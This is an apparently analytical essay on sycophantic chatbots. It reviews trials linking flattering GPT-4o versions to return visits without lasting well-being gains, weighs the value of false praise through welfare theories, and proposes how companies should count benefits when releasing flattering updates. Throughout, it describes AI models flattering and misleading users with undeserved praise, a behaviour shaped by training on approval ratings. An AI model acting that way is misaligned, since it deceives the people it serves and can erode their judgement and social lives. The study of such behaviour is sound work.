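None of these trials isolated flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) isolated it in a study of 1,364 American adults. Each person was assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. For the neutral version, the researchers used a second model to remove the approving language from GPT-4o's replies.

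People who used the sycophantic version felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people who used the neutral one. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over time. In Kirk's trial, the friendlier models lost much of their appeal within a month, but Ibrahim and colleagues saw little sign of people tiring of agreement.

Outside the conversations, the sycophantic version brought no measurable benefit. People who used it didn't feel better understood by others, and their emotional well-being was no different from that of people who used the neutral or challenging version. They spent as much time with other people but were less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

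Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people came to compare their friends with a chatbot that seemed to understand them effortlessly. People in the neutral group felt more understood by others than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The loss of satisfaction was small and the result exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. Still, it is the most direct evidence that flattery can make users want to return while slightly worsening something that matters to them.

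In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one to continue with.

### Using a chatbot or going without

*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that little research estimates the effect of using chatbots compared with abstaining. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) used the method of the Facebook experiments. It recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI, and randomly assigned them to stop for either one day or two weeks.

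The people who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks became less lonely and saw more of other people. Only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so they suggest that even practical use may displace human contact. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet misses any chat that would have followed.

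This is evidence against the assumption that practical visits are pure benefit. But participants also gave up the AI's help, and a loneliness scale doesn't measure that loss. People who valued AI at more than $40 a week couldn't take part, and they may gain the most from it. Participants also knew which group they were in and may have made a point of seeing friends, although asking the control group to stop using AI for a day should have reduced this effect.

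For periods longer than a month, the evidence is observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still deeply involved reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. The associations were small, and nearly two thirds of the original group had dropped out. The researchers measured use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether users saw less of their friends because of the chatbot or turned to it after losing friends.

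### Evidence that chatbots help

Kirk and colleagues cite several studies with more favourable results. These include De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Heffner and colleagues' work on happiness after conversations with AI, and research on students who credited a chatbot with easing suicidal thoughts. These results are consistent with the month-long trials if the relief is real but brief. In Kirk's trial, people felt better, by 2.5 points out of 100, just after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but the difference shrank over the month.

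Brief relief can still add up. If a widower feels less alone for an hour every evening, he has had 30 better hours by the end of the month, even if he reports feeling as lonely as before the next morning. Trials that compare only the first and last days miss this benefit. To measure it, researchers would have to ask people how they feel at random moments through the day, including the hours when they might otherwise have phoned someone.

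*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a longer trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, so a product can bring people back without flattering them.

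Chatbots built for therapy might do better, since their designers aim to help users recover rather than win their approval. Luettgau and colleagues describe an active field that hasn't agreed on whether the effects last. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reports that users of the therapy app Ash functioned better after using it, and earlier work by the same group found that users phoned friends and family more often. There was no control group, and people often start using such an app at a low point from which many would have recovered anyway.

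In the Ash study, users' sense of working well with the chatbot correlated with all four measures of engagement, but improvement in their daily functioning correlated mainly with how consistently they used it. If that holds up in a randomised trial, regular visits would be a better sign of benefit than long ones, at least in therapy.

These trials mostly measured mood, loneliness and social contact, so the case for practical use rests on other evidence, such as whether a program runs. Ratings of helpfulness may also be useful. In Kirk's trial they didn't rise with friendliness, and the small difference between friendly and formal models stayed stable over the month. Charm may therefore affect ratings of helpfulness less than ratings of enjoyment. But people in Ibrahim's trial rated the sycophantic version more helpful, so flattery can still raise helpfulness ratings.

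How useful and close a chatbot seems depends partly on familiarity. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026, *Tailored to you*) had 992 people talk with a model about relationships on five consecutive days, and found that repeated use changed these impressions more than personalisation did. If ratings rise after an update, a company therefore needs a control group that has used the chatbot just as much without the update to tell whether the update caused the rise.

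### When a rise in retention is evidence of benefit

Suppose an update raises next-day retention from 50 to 51 users in 100, and a well-being survey finds no difference between the old and new versions. The extra visits could still do harm. If they lowered the well-being of the one extra person in each hundred by a tenth of a standard deviation, about the size of the gain from leaving Facebook, the average would fall by only 0.001 standard deviations. A company would need answers from about 16 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that. A survey of any ordinary size would miss a harm or benefit that small.

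Researchers can get a clearer answer by changing how often people visit without changing the model. A company could send daily reminders to a random half of its users and calculate

effect of one extra day of use = difference in well-being / difference in days of use

If the reminders raised use from 10 to 14 days a month, and loneliness on a four-point scale from 2.20 to 2.24, each extra day would add 0.01 points. This calculation is valid only if the reminders affect loneliness through use alone, and it describes people who respond to reminders, who may differ from those who respond to praise. The result would still show whether more use of the existing product tends to help or hurt, which the correlation with heavy use cannot show.

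Retention is good evidence of benefit when the people who come back also get more done, by a test that doesn't depend on the chatbot's opinion, such as whether their code runs, how they score on exams, or whether a therapy patient returns to work. These people are relying on something that works. The evidence is stronger still if they stop using the chatbot once the job is finished.

If people use a chatbot more often and enjoy it, but neither their work nor their lives improve over several weeks, their continued use is evidence of little beyond enjoyment. Most of the month-long results fit this pattern. The trials mainly tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, and the longest randomised trial lasted four weeks, so the effects of newer models or longer use could differ.

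A rise in retention points to harm if people want the chatbot more but like it less, see less of their friends, or become less satisfied with other people. None of these signs is conclusive alone, but each is stronger evidence if it appears in a randomised comparison of the new version with the old. For a flattering update like HH, the trials by Kirk and by Ibrahim suggest that extra visits due to warmth and praise would have brought users no lasting improvement in mood or social life, and some risk of dependence. Any extra visits due to better chemistry answers would need a separate estimate.

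## Whether pleasure from flattery is a benefit

In the month-long trials, warm and flattering chatbots pleased people but didn't leave them measurably better off. A company could still argue that the pleasure itself counts as a benefit. An update that gives someone a pleasant half-hour every evening may benefit them even if nothing else in their life improves.

In a hypothetical case, a woman called Ines writes a poor novel and shows chapters to a chatbot. It tells her the book is exceptional, and she loves hearing it. She never sends the book to a publisher or spends money on it, and she dies without learning the truth. The example excludes bad consequences because nearly everyone agrees that they would count against the praise. People disagree about whether her pleasure was good for her.

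### Three theories of welfare

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorts theories of welfare into three kinds. According to hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. Parfit doubts that all pleasures feel alike, since quenching a thirst has little in common with reading a tragedy. He thinks they are alike in that people want them while they are having them. For a hedonist, only what Ines can notice in her own mind is good or bad for her. The praise feels the same whether or not it is true, so her pleasure counts in full. A hedonist could still prefer a candid chatbot, but only if Ines would have enjoyed her life more with it, perhaps by learning to write better.

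According to desire-fulfilment theories, the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils her desires. Parfit thinks this is too broad. If you meet a sick stranger, hope that he recovers, and never hear that he did, his recovery hasn't made your life better. Parfit describes a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off if people deceive him, even if he never finds out. Ines gets the pleasant evenings she wants, but she probably also wants to have written a good novel and to hear an honest opinion of it, and she gets neither. Whether the praise was good for her overall depends on how strong these desires are.

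Adding up fulfilled desires gives odd results when a product creates the desires. Parfit imagines being injected with an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. Every morning you wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and one is always available. If we simply add up fulfilled desires, the drug has improved your life. Parfit finds that implausible and prefers to count only a person's preferences about her life as a whole, or about a whole part of it. If Ines came to crave praise every night, he would ask whether she preferred a life with this craving in it, rather than count each night's satisfaction separately. He would also ask what she would have preferred if she had lived differently. So she could have been better off with a candid chatbot even if she was always glad to have had the flattering one.

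Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge and the development of one's abilities, and many philosophers would add friendship. His examples of bad things include being deceived, being manipulated, and taking aesthetic pleasure in something ugly. If a bad novel is ugly in this sense, Ines's delight in her own prose might itself be bad for her. Other lists include pleasure among the goods, so her delight would be good for her even though being deceived would be bad for her.

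Parfit ends by suggesting, but not committing to, a composite view in which knowledge is worth little to someone who takes no pleasure in it, and pleasure is worth little when its object is worthless. On this view, Ines's enjoyment of being called brilliant would have almost no value, but her enjoyment of the writing itself might have a good deal.

| Theory | Value of Ines's pleasure in the praise | Effect of the deception itself |
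|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Full | None |
| Success Theory | Full, if she wanted pleasant evenings | A separate harm, if she wanted the truth |
| Objective list | Good on some lists, bad on others | A separate harm |
| Composite view | Little or none | It takes away the value of the pleasure |

### The experience machine

Only hedonists give Ines's pleasure full value and deduct nothing for the deception. The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reviews the debate about it. Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked, such as writing a great poem or being loved, for the rest of their lives. Once inside, they would not remember entering. Everyone else could use a machine too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others.

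Most people say they wouldn't plug into Nozick's experience machine, although they should want to if all that mattered was how life feels. In a 2014 study by Weijers, 84 per cent refused, and in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, 71 per cent refused. This doesn't prove that hedonism is false, because a majority can want something that isn't good for them. Nozick's supporters argue instead that the best explanation for so many people caring about reality is that contact with it is worth having.

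Critics have found other explanations for why people refuse. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study didn't accept the terms of the story, for example because they worried the machine might break down. Some mentioned their responsibilities to others, which is a moral reason to stay outside but doesn't show that life inside would be worse for the person living it.

People may also refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they prefer to keep the life they have. In 1994 Kolber proposed telling people that they were already in the machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When De Brigard tried this, only 13 per cent chose reality over a more pleasant life in the machine. If people valued reality as much as Nozick thought, many more should have chosen to leave. But they might have chosen to stay because leaving would have meant losing everyone they knew.

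Weijers tried to remove people's preference for the familiar by asking them to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in an experience machine. In this version, 55 per cent chose the machine, roughly 40 points more than in Nozick's story. Weijers attributed only about 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to choosing for somebody else, and 16 to removing other distractions from the story. The remaining 45 per cent chose reality for the stranger although it meant less pleasure.

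De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. That supports the value of simulated experience, but Second Life users know that the world is virtual, while Ines doesn't know that the praise is empty. Her case is therefore more about deception than about whether virtual experiences have value.

A story by the philosopher Shelly Kagan is closer to hers. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they have all been deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think another man who had the same experiences but was really loved had a better life. Nobody in this comparison has to leave a familiar life or give up any pleasure, so the objections about the status quo don't apply.

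But if a true life and a deceived one are equally pleasant, a preference for the true one can't show how much truth is worth. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that truth matters for its own sake should pick the true life, just as one would accept a free lottery ticket. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the freebie problem. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suspect that moral judgement also affects people's answers, because a life of real achievement usually does more for others.

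These experiments give some reason to count Ines's pleasure at less than its full value, but they don't show how much less. A company would learn more by asking its own users about the trade-off, such as how many of ten pleasant evenings they would give up to find out what a competent reader thought of their work. A higher number would mean that a user cares more about the truth.

How the pleasure comes about also matters. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that made people feel wonderful but left their view of the world intact, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A chatbot's jokes are like the pill, since Ines can enjoy them without believing anything false, but its compliments about her novel please her only because she believes them.

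### Whether flattering beliefs do people good

Someone who grants that truth matters can still defend flattery by arguing that believing well of oneself brings other benefits. *Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988) presents evidence that most people hold three mild illusions: they see themselves as better than they are, overestimate their control over events, and are too optimistic about the future. Researchers can check some self-views directly, for example by comparing how people remember doing on a task with the result they were given. For more subjective ones, such as how happy someone is, they compare self-ratings across a group. If most people think they are happier or better at driving than most others, some of them must be wrong.

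Mildly depressed people and people with low self-esteem tended to have more balanced views of themselves. Taylor and Brown concluded that positive illusions promote happiness, care for others and productive work. The mechanism is clearest for productive work. Someone who overrates her chances tries harder and gives up later, so she succeeds more often than she would with an accurate estimate. On this account, Ines's inflated opinion of her first novel might keep her writing until she produces a good second one.

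Taylor and Brown acknowledged that much of their evidence was correlational, so happiness could also cause the illusions. They had some experimental evidence too. In one experiment, people who succeeded at a task felt better if they were led to credit themselves rather than the task. They also listed risks of the illusions, such as pursuing an unsuitable career or ignoring a danger to one's health.

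Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health*, examined the logic and evidence, including more recent studies, and concluded that the claim that positive illusions foster mental health "remains unproven". Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* that their critics had concentrated on three pages about how common illusions are, although the case for the benefits of illusions came later in the article. Block and Colvin (1994) responded under the same title that the two interpretations could not be reconciled, and urged readers to judge for themselves.

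Later research partly supported Taylor and Brown. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) combined 299 samples totaling 126,916 people. People with unrealistically positive views of themselves tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed, and such views also predicted better adjustment later on. Self-enhancers made a better impression than others on strangers, but not on people who had known them for a long time. Those who exaggerated their competence also struck others as less warm. Because people who overrate their abilities may also overrate their happiness, Dufner and colleagues looked at reports from others as well.

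Science News' *Self-illusions come back to bite students* reports research by Robins and Beer, who found that in academic life the long-term harms of having an inflated view of oneself outweigh the short-term benefits. Robins suggests that students with such views disengage emotionally when they fall short of their own expectations.

The most useful result for a company distinguishes thinking well of oneself from thinking too well of oneself. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their reasoning at 7 out of 10, but tests put Ana at 7 and Ben at 5. If illusions help, Ben should be better adjusted than Ana, but if a favourable self-view helps, they should be about equally well adjusted. *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?* (Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, 2019) compared these and other hypotheses using data on 2,823 people. A favourable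 self-view was the best predictor of most measures of adjustment. The evidence generally went against both the idea that a slight illusion is best and the idea that accuracy is best.

This weakens the case for flattery, because it suggests that deserved praise would do as much good as false praise. A chatbot could truthfully tell Ines that finishing a novel takes unusual persistence, or show her which chapter is her best. But the research doesn't support the claim that her false belief must be making her miserable.

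None of these studies tested flattery from a chatbot. They measured opinions that people had formed for themselves while others occasionally disagreed with them. Taylor and Brown describe how friends and family already soften bad news and play up a person's strengths. A flattering chatbot adds to this filtering, and can explain away a rejection letter at any hour. Illusions that are harmless when occasionally corrected may be less so if a chatbot keeps restoring them.

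*Is Realism Really Bad for You?* (2008), a philosopher's answer to Taylor and Brown, treats happiness as fulfilment in a life that is also objectively worthwhile. On this view, a man who is wrongly sure that his mediocre work is excellent isn't truly happy. But the paper allows that ignorance can be better than knowledge when the truth could only crush someone and not knowing it does no harm. The circumstances of a child's brutal death may be such a truth. The faults of a novel usually aren't, since a writer can learn from them. If Ines were ninety and had a week to live, the case for telling her the truth would be much weaker.

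### Whether to exclude a benefit obtained by deception

A company might leave this pleasure out of its calculation however much good it did. The argument for doing so runs:

1. Ines enjoys the praise because she believes something false that the chatbot told her.
2. She never agreed to be misled, and she showed it her chapters because she wanted to know what it thought of them.
3. The false praise deprives her of control over her own judgement, since she can't assess her work while her main source of information about it is unreliable.
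4. Someone who influences another person in this way may not claim credit for the pleasure it gives.

The conclusion concerns what a company may count, and it doesn't depend on any theory of welfare. Even a hedonist who thinks the pleasure was good for Ines could accept it. Suppose a carer steals an old man's savings and shows him forged bank statements, which delight him. His delight may be real, but nobody would let the carer subtract it from the harm of the theft. In a 1986 essay, "Laundering Preferences", the political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a comparable step in public decisions, arguing that some preferences can be screened out before the rest are added up.

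Unlike the carer, who takes something from the old man, the chatbot mostly gives Ines something she enjoys. Its false praise looks more like a white lie, which most people excuse when it is kind. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that people judge white lies too leniently because they look at each lie separately and from the liar's side, and so miss the harm that builds up. Her point applies more strongly to a model than to a friend, because a flattering update gives the same false encouragement to everyone who shows it a manuscript, while a friend who overpraises the novel misleads one person, who can ask other friends.

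The argument seems too broad, because it also excludes the pleasure people get from tact and encouragement. For example, a violin teacher tells a seven-year-old that her first concert was wonderful, or a guest praises an overcooked dinner. If a company could not count any pleasure of this kind as a benefit, it would be holding its chatbot to a standard that few decent people meet.

The argument doesn't rule out tact that requires no false beliefs, and much tact is of this kind. The teacher can praise the girl's courage and leave her intonation for next week's lesson. "Keep going" is advice, and a person can sincerely give it to a bad writer. The host who hears that dinner was lovely usually knows that guests always say so, and has more or less agreed to the custom. Ines could also agree to be flattered, by telling the chatbot that she only wants cheering on tonight. The second and third premises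 would then be false, and her enjoyment could count as a benefit.

One unclear case is a reply that praises Ines's dialogue accurately but never mentions the plot. It contains no false statement, but it may leave her thinking that the plot is fine. One could ask whether she would still enjoy the compliment if she knew how the chatbot had chosen what to say. She probably would if it had picked out her best scene because it was her best, but probably not if it would have found something to rave about in any manuscript.

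The second and third premises give good reasons to object to the deception, but they don't establish that the pleasure was worth nothing to Ines. We could respect them equally well by counting her pleasure in full and counting the deception as a harm. Either discounting the pleasure or counting the deception separately can work, but carelessly doing both counts the same falsehood twice.

### Counting the falsehood once

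Now suppose the praise convinces Ines that she has nothing to learn, so she turns down a writing course she would have enjoyed. Her pleasure in the praise adds 6 units to her welfare. Being deceived about something she cares about lowers it by 4, and missing the course lowers it by 3. All three figures are invented.

One analyst counts the pleasure as 6 and subtracts the full honesty loss of 7, for a total of −1. Another reduces the pleasure from 6 to 2 because it rests on a falsehood, then subtracts only 3 for the missed course. Her total is also −1. A third reduces the pleasure to 2 but still subtracts the full 7. He gets −5 because he has deducted the same 4 units twice.

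| Method | Pleasure | Deception | Missed course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count pleasure in full, charge all costs | 6 | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Discount pleasure, charge only the consequence | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Discount pleasure and charge all costs | 2 | −4 | −3 | −5 |
| Exclude pleasure, charge only the consequence | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Exclude pleasure and charge all costs | 0 | −4 | −3 | −7 |

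The mistake can reverse a decision. If the same update also made the chatbot better at remembering Ines's projects, a benefit worth 3 units, the first two analysts would find a net gain of 2. The third would find a net loss of 2 and might reject the update, even though it left her better off by his own figures.

Excluding the pleasure altogether removes 6 units, more than the 4 units by which the deception harms her. Anyone who excludes it already treats the falsehood as a reason to disregard the whole benefit, so subtracting those 4 units as well needs a separate justification. There may be one. Somebody could hold both that pleasure in a bad novel is worthless because the novel is bad, and that being deceived is bad for people whether or not they enjoy it. These claims are about different things, so −7 could then be the right total.

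An analyst can check this by imagining that Ines had believed the praise but taken no pleasure in it. If the analyst would still assign a harm of 4 to the deception, it counts as a harm in its own right, and she needs a different reason to discount the pleasure. If she would assign no harm, the falsehood mattered to her only because it spoiled the pleasure, so it should only reduce the benefit.

The check applies only to the falsehood's effect on Ines's own welfare. Harm to other people is always counted separately. If she persuades three members of her writing group to trust the chatbot's reviews, giving less weight to her pleasure does not account for their losses.

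Companies can also make the opposite mistake and not count the deception at all, especially when different teams handle ratings and honesty. The ratings team might leave the pleasure at 6 because it expects the honesty team to subtract something for the deception. The honesty team might subtract only for the missed course because it assumes the ratings team has already lowered the value of the pleasure. The total would then be 3, the same as a hedonist's, although nobody at the company had decided that deception was harmless.

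## What belongs on the benefit side of a release decision

A company with separate teams for ratings and honesty can easily count a falsehood twice or not at all. It can avoid both errors by having one reviewer list all of an update's benefits in one place. For each benefit, the reviewer should record who gains, what alternative the gain is measured against and how good the evidence is.

### Users, the company and other people

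Suppose Marta pays $20 a month for a chatbot that praises her umbrella repair shop. The company gains $20 minus the cost of serving her, and Marta gains whatever the chatbot is really worth to her minus the $20. Her brother lends her money because the chatbot's sales forecast impressed him, and he will probably lose it. If a reviewer added these amounts together, the total could be positive even if only the company gained. The reviewer therefore needs to list gains and losses separately for users, the company and third parties.

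A chatbot can help or harm people other than its users. A woman who uses one to sort out her father's insurance claim is helping him, and a programmer's colleagues benefit when her code works. But if a chatbot flatters a user who has quarreled with his sister, she may never get an apology. An A/B test misses both kinds of effect because it records only what users do.

In *Position*, a paper calling for chatbots that serve people's long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that companies train chatbots to maximise the current user's satisfaction, and so mostly miss the effects on anyone else. They also want companies to check whether chatbots agree more readily with some groups of users than with others. To start filling in the third-party column, a reviewer could have people read a sample of conversations about quarrels and judge how fairly each reply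 treats the absent person. Asking the absent person would be better, but the company usually can't.

### What engagement is worth to the company

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-5 gave over two thirds fewer sycophantic replies. Two months later Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told all employees the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

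In December Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he asked staff to put off work on autonomous agents and advertising to improve ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low, the memo's top priority was "better use of user signals", so that OpenAI would lead rankings such as LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. OpenAI had signed deals worth up to $1.4 trillion for data centres and chips, and the Journal thought it might be unable to pay for them if rivals kept taking its market share.

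Newsday reported that the memo also called for more speed, reliability and personalisation. A faster, more reliable chatbot would probably bring people back too, and it would be a better product. So a target for daily users doesn't prove that a company means to flatter anyone. But the number of daily users won't show whether staff met the target with a faster model or a more flattering one.

Flattery can also cost a company money. On 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, she alleges that it concealed features that make ChatGPT sycophantic, to keep people, including minors, on the platform as long as possible. Tom's Hardware counts at least 13 lawsuits connected with GPT-4o. Whatever the courts decide, a release decision should weigh the legal bills against the company's revenue and count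 any harm to users separately.

### Why revenue is a separate entry

Revenue doesn't measure what users gain, because users pay it. If a chatbot is worth $35 a month to a user and costs her $20, she gains $15. Suppose an update then flatters her into believing it is worth $50, and the company raises the price to $40. Its revenue from her doubles, but if the chatbot is still worth only $35 to her, she now loses $5 a month.

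People can keep paying for a chatbot that gives them bad advice, as Marta does because she can't yet tell that the advice is bad. This weakens the argument OpenAI made in August 2025, when it told users "Our goals are aligned with yours" on the grounds that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to keep paying for it.

A company can reply that revenue pays for things users need. Most people use chatbots for free, so someone else has to cover the cost, and safety work is expensive too. OpenAI consulted 170 mental health professionals in 2025 and then worked with more than 80 licensed experts on a new evaluation, according to Tom's Hardware.

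If a company uses revenue from engagement to pay for free access or safety work, a reviewer can count the access or the safety work itself as a benefit. Suppose the flattery in an update brings in $100 million a year, and the company spends $10 million of it on free access that it wouldn't otherwise have provided. The reviewer can enter the value of that access as a benefit to users and the remaining $90 million as a benefit to the company. If the company would have paid for the access anyway, the access isn't a benefit of the flattery.

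### The same update without the flattery

Suppose an update improves a chatbot's memory and its knowledge of chemistry, but also makes it more flattering. Even though the new model helps users more than the old one, a reviewer shouldn't use these improvements to offset the harm done by the flattery if the company could release them without it, because users don't need to accept the flattery to get them.

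The right comparison for a flattering update is the same update without the flattery. Companies already do much of the work needed to build that version. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI explained that it often tests many small training changes independently and then combines them in a single model. It could leave out the change suspected of causing flattery and test the model again.

The company can see what each part of the update contributes by adding a fourth group to the three-group test described earlier. This group gets a chatbot with the old abilities and a flattering tone. In this invented example, each group uses one version for four weeks. The company records how many people are still active in the fourth week and how many tasks they complete correctly, using a check that doesn't depend on the user's or the chatbot's opinion.

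| Version | Still active in week four | Tasks completed correctly per 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Old abilities, candid tone (the old model) | 50.0% | 200 |
| New abilities, candid tone | 51.0% | 212 |
| Old abilities, flattering tone | 51.5% | 198 |
| New abilities, flattering tone (the proposed update) | 53.0% | 208 |

The new abilities alone raise retention by 1.0 point, and the flattering tone alone raises it by 1.5. Together they raise it by 3.0, which leaves half a point that neither produces alone. Statisticians call this the interaction:

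interaction = both changes − abilities only − tone only + neither

With the figures in the table, that is 53.0 − 51.0 − 51.5 + 50.0 = 0.5. Better memory could cause such an effect, because a chatbot that remembers Marta's shop can praise it in more detail. OpenAI has seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

Retention is 3 points higher with the update than with the old model, and users complete 8 more tasks per 100 people. Retention is also 2 points higher than with the same update in a candid tone, but users complete 4 fewer tasks per 100 people. The flattery brought more people back but reduced the number of tasks users completed overall. An ordinary A/B test against the old model would not have shown this loss, because the update's new abilities more than made up for it.

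The interaction is partly an effect of the flattery here, because the company would lose it by removing the flattery. It could still have value, since praise might keep a student working with a new chemistry tutor long enough to pass an exam. But then correct answers should rise along with visits, and in this example they fall.

Comparing an update with the old model is even more misleading if the old model already flatters people. In the table, moving from the flattering version with old abilities to the proposed update raises retention by 1.5 points and completed tasks by 10 per 100 people. Users would complete 4 more tasks per 100 people with a candid version, but because the tone hasn't changed, a reviewer could conclude that flattery played no part. OpenAI was probably in this position with HH, since the model it was replacing was also sycophantic.

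The most important comparison, between the flattering and candid updates, also needs the fewest people. A company would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 2-point difference in retention. Detecting the half-point interaction would take about 314,000 people in each of the four groups. A large company could run either test, but a smaller one could skip the interaction and still learn how much the flattery added to retention.

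Making a candid version that is otherwise the same is harder. For an update like HH, the company could retrain the model without the reward for thumbs ratings, which it blamed for the problem. Telling the finished model to be candid would be quicker, but Anderson and colleagues argue that such design changes keep conflicting with what the model learned in training. With either method, the two versions still have to match in friendliness and ability.

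GPT-4o is a rough real-world example of a model's manner changing without much change in its abilities. According to Low's repost, people who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on users' preferences improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, yet did far better than expected on LM Arena. This suggests that much of the model's popularity came from the way it talked. But flattery may not explain all of that popularity, because the way a model talks also includes how clearly it explains things and how well it drafts emails, which science tests don't measure.

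If the company has no candid version ready, the new abilities count in favour of releasing the flattering one, but only for as long as users would otherwise have to wait. Suppose the new abilities give users 8 extra correct tasks per 100 people every four weeks, and a candid version would take six more weeks. Releasing the flattering version early then gives users 12 extra correct tasks per 100 people. A reviewer who kept counting the gain after those six weeks would be ignoring the better model that could have replaced the flattering one.

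### Filling in the users' column

The table sorts the entries that companies are most likely to propose.

| Proposed entry | Treatment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done better or faster | Count in full | Task success, compared with the same update without flattery |
| Enjoyment that depends on no false belief | Count in full | Users' reports of how they feel, or their explicit request for praise |
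| Getting new abilities sooner | Count in full, for the delay only | A realistic date for the candid version |
| Higher ratings | Discount | Ratings of the same replies some weeks later |
| More return visits | Discount | A long holdout that measures welfare |
| Pleasure in undeserved praise | Discount, or count the deception as a cost | A stated view of what makes a life go well |
| More minutes or messages | Strike out | None would be enough |
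| Revenue | Strike out and move to the company's column | The company's accounts |
| Abilities available without the flattery | Strike out when defending the flattery | The comparison with a candid version |

Task success, judged by an independent test, comes first because it is usually the closest a company can get to observing the benefit itself. Time saved also counts if the work is equally good. Including both completed tasks and the visits in which people completed them would count the same benefit twice.

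For advice about a career or a marriage, no such test exists, and delayed ratings are the best substitute. Suppose 74 per cent of users approve of the flattering version's replies on the spot, compared with 70 per cent for the candid version. When the company shows people the same replies a month later, approval is 66 per cent for the flattering version and 65 per cent for the candid one. The flattering version's lead has shrunk from four points to one, so the reviewer should count only one point as a benefit. Even that may overstate the benefit, since delayed ratings miss harm that users haven't noticed and leave out many of the people who have stopped using the chatbot.

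Return visits deserve some weight when the company has not measured outcomes, because people tend to give up on products that never help them. The amount of weight should depend on evidence about the kind of update being reviewed. If a long holdout experiment on an earlier, similar update found that people visited more but were no better off, the reviewer should count the extra visits as little or no benefit. If nobody has run such an experiment, the reviewer should enter a wide range that includes zero, and also negative values if there are signs of dependence.

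The pleasure of undeserved praise is the one entry that evidence can't settle, because theories of welfare differ on whether it counts as a benefit. The reviewer should say which view she has taken and show the total under another view as well. If both views lead to the same decision, the disagreement doesn't matter. She should also check that nobody has subtracted the deception twice, once from the benefits and again as a cost.

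Harm to vulnerable users needs to be counted separately, because averages can hide it. OpenAI estimated after releasing GPT-5 that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people. The chatbot didn't necessarily cause these problems, but the estimates indicate how many people's problems an update could make worse.

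An ordinary test can easily miss harm to such a small group. Suppose an update raises the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.08 per cent, an additional 80,000 people. With 100,000 people in each group, the company would see about 70 cases on the old version and 80 on the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. It would need about a million in each group, with roughly 700 and 800 cases, for the difference to be one that chance would rarely produce. Simulated conversations are a safer place to start because they don't expose anyone who is ill to a worse model.

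The reviewer should also report results for heavy users separately, defining them by how much they used the chatbot before the test. If she picked the heaviest users at the end, the two groups of heavy users would no longer be comparable. The flattering version might have turned some contented occasional users into heavy ones, which would raise the average well-being of its heavy users without making anybody better off.

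### What companies publish and measure

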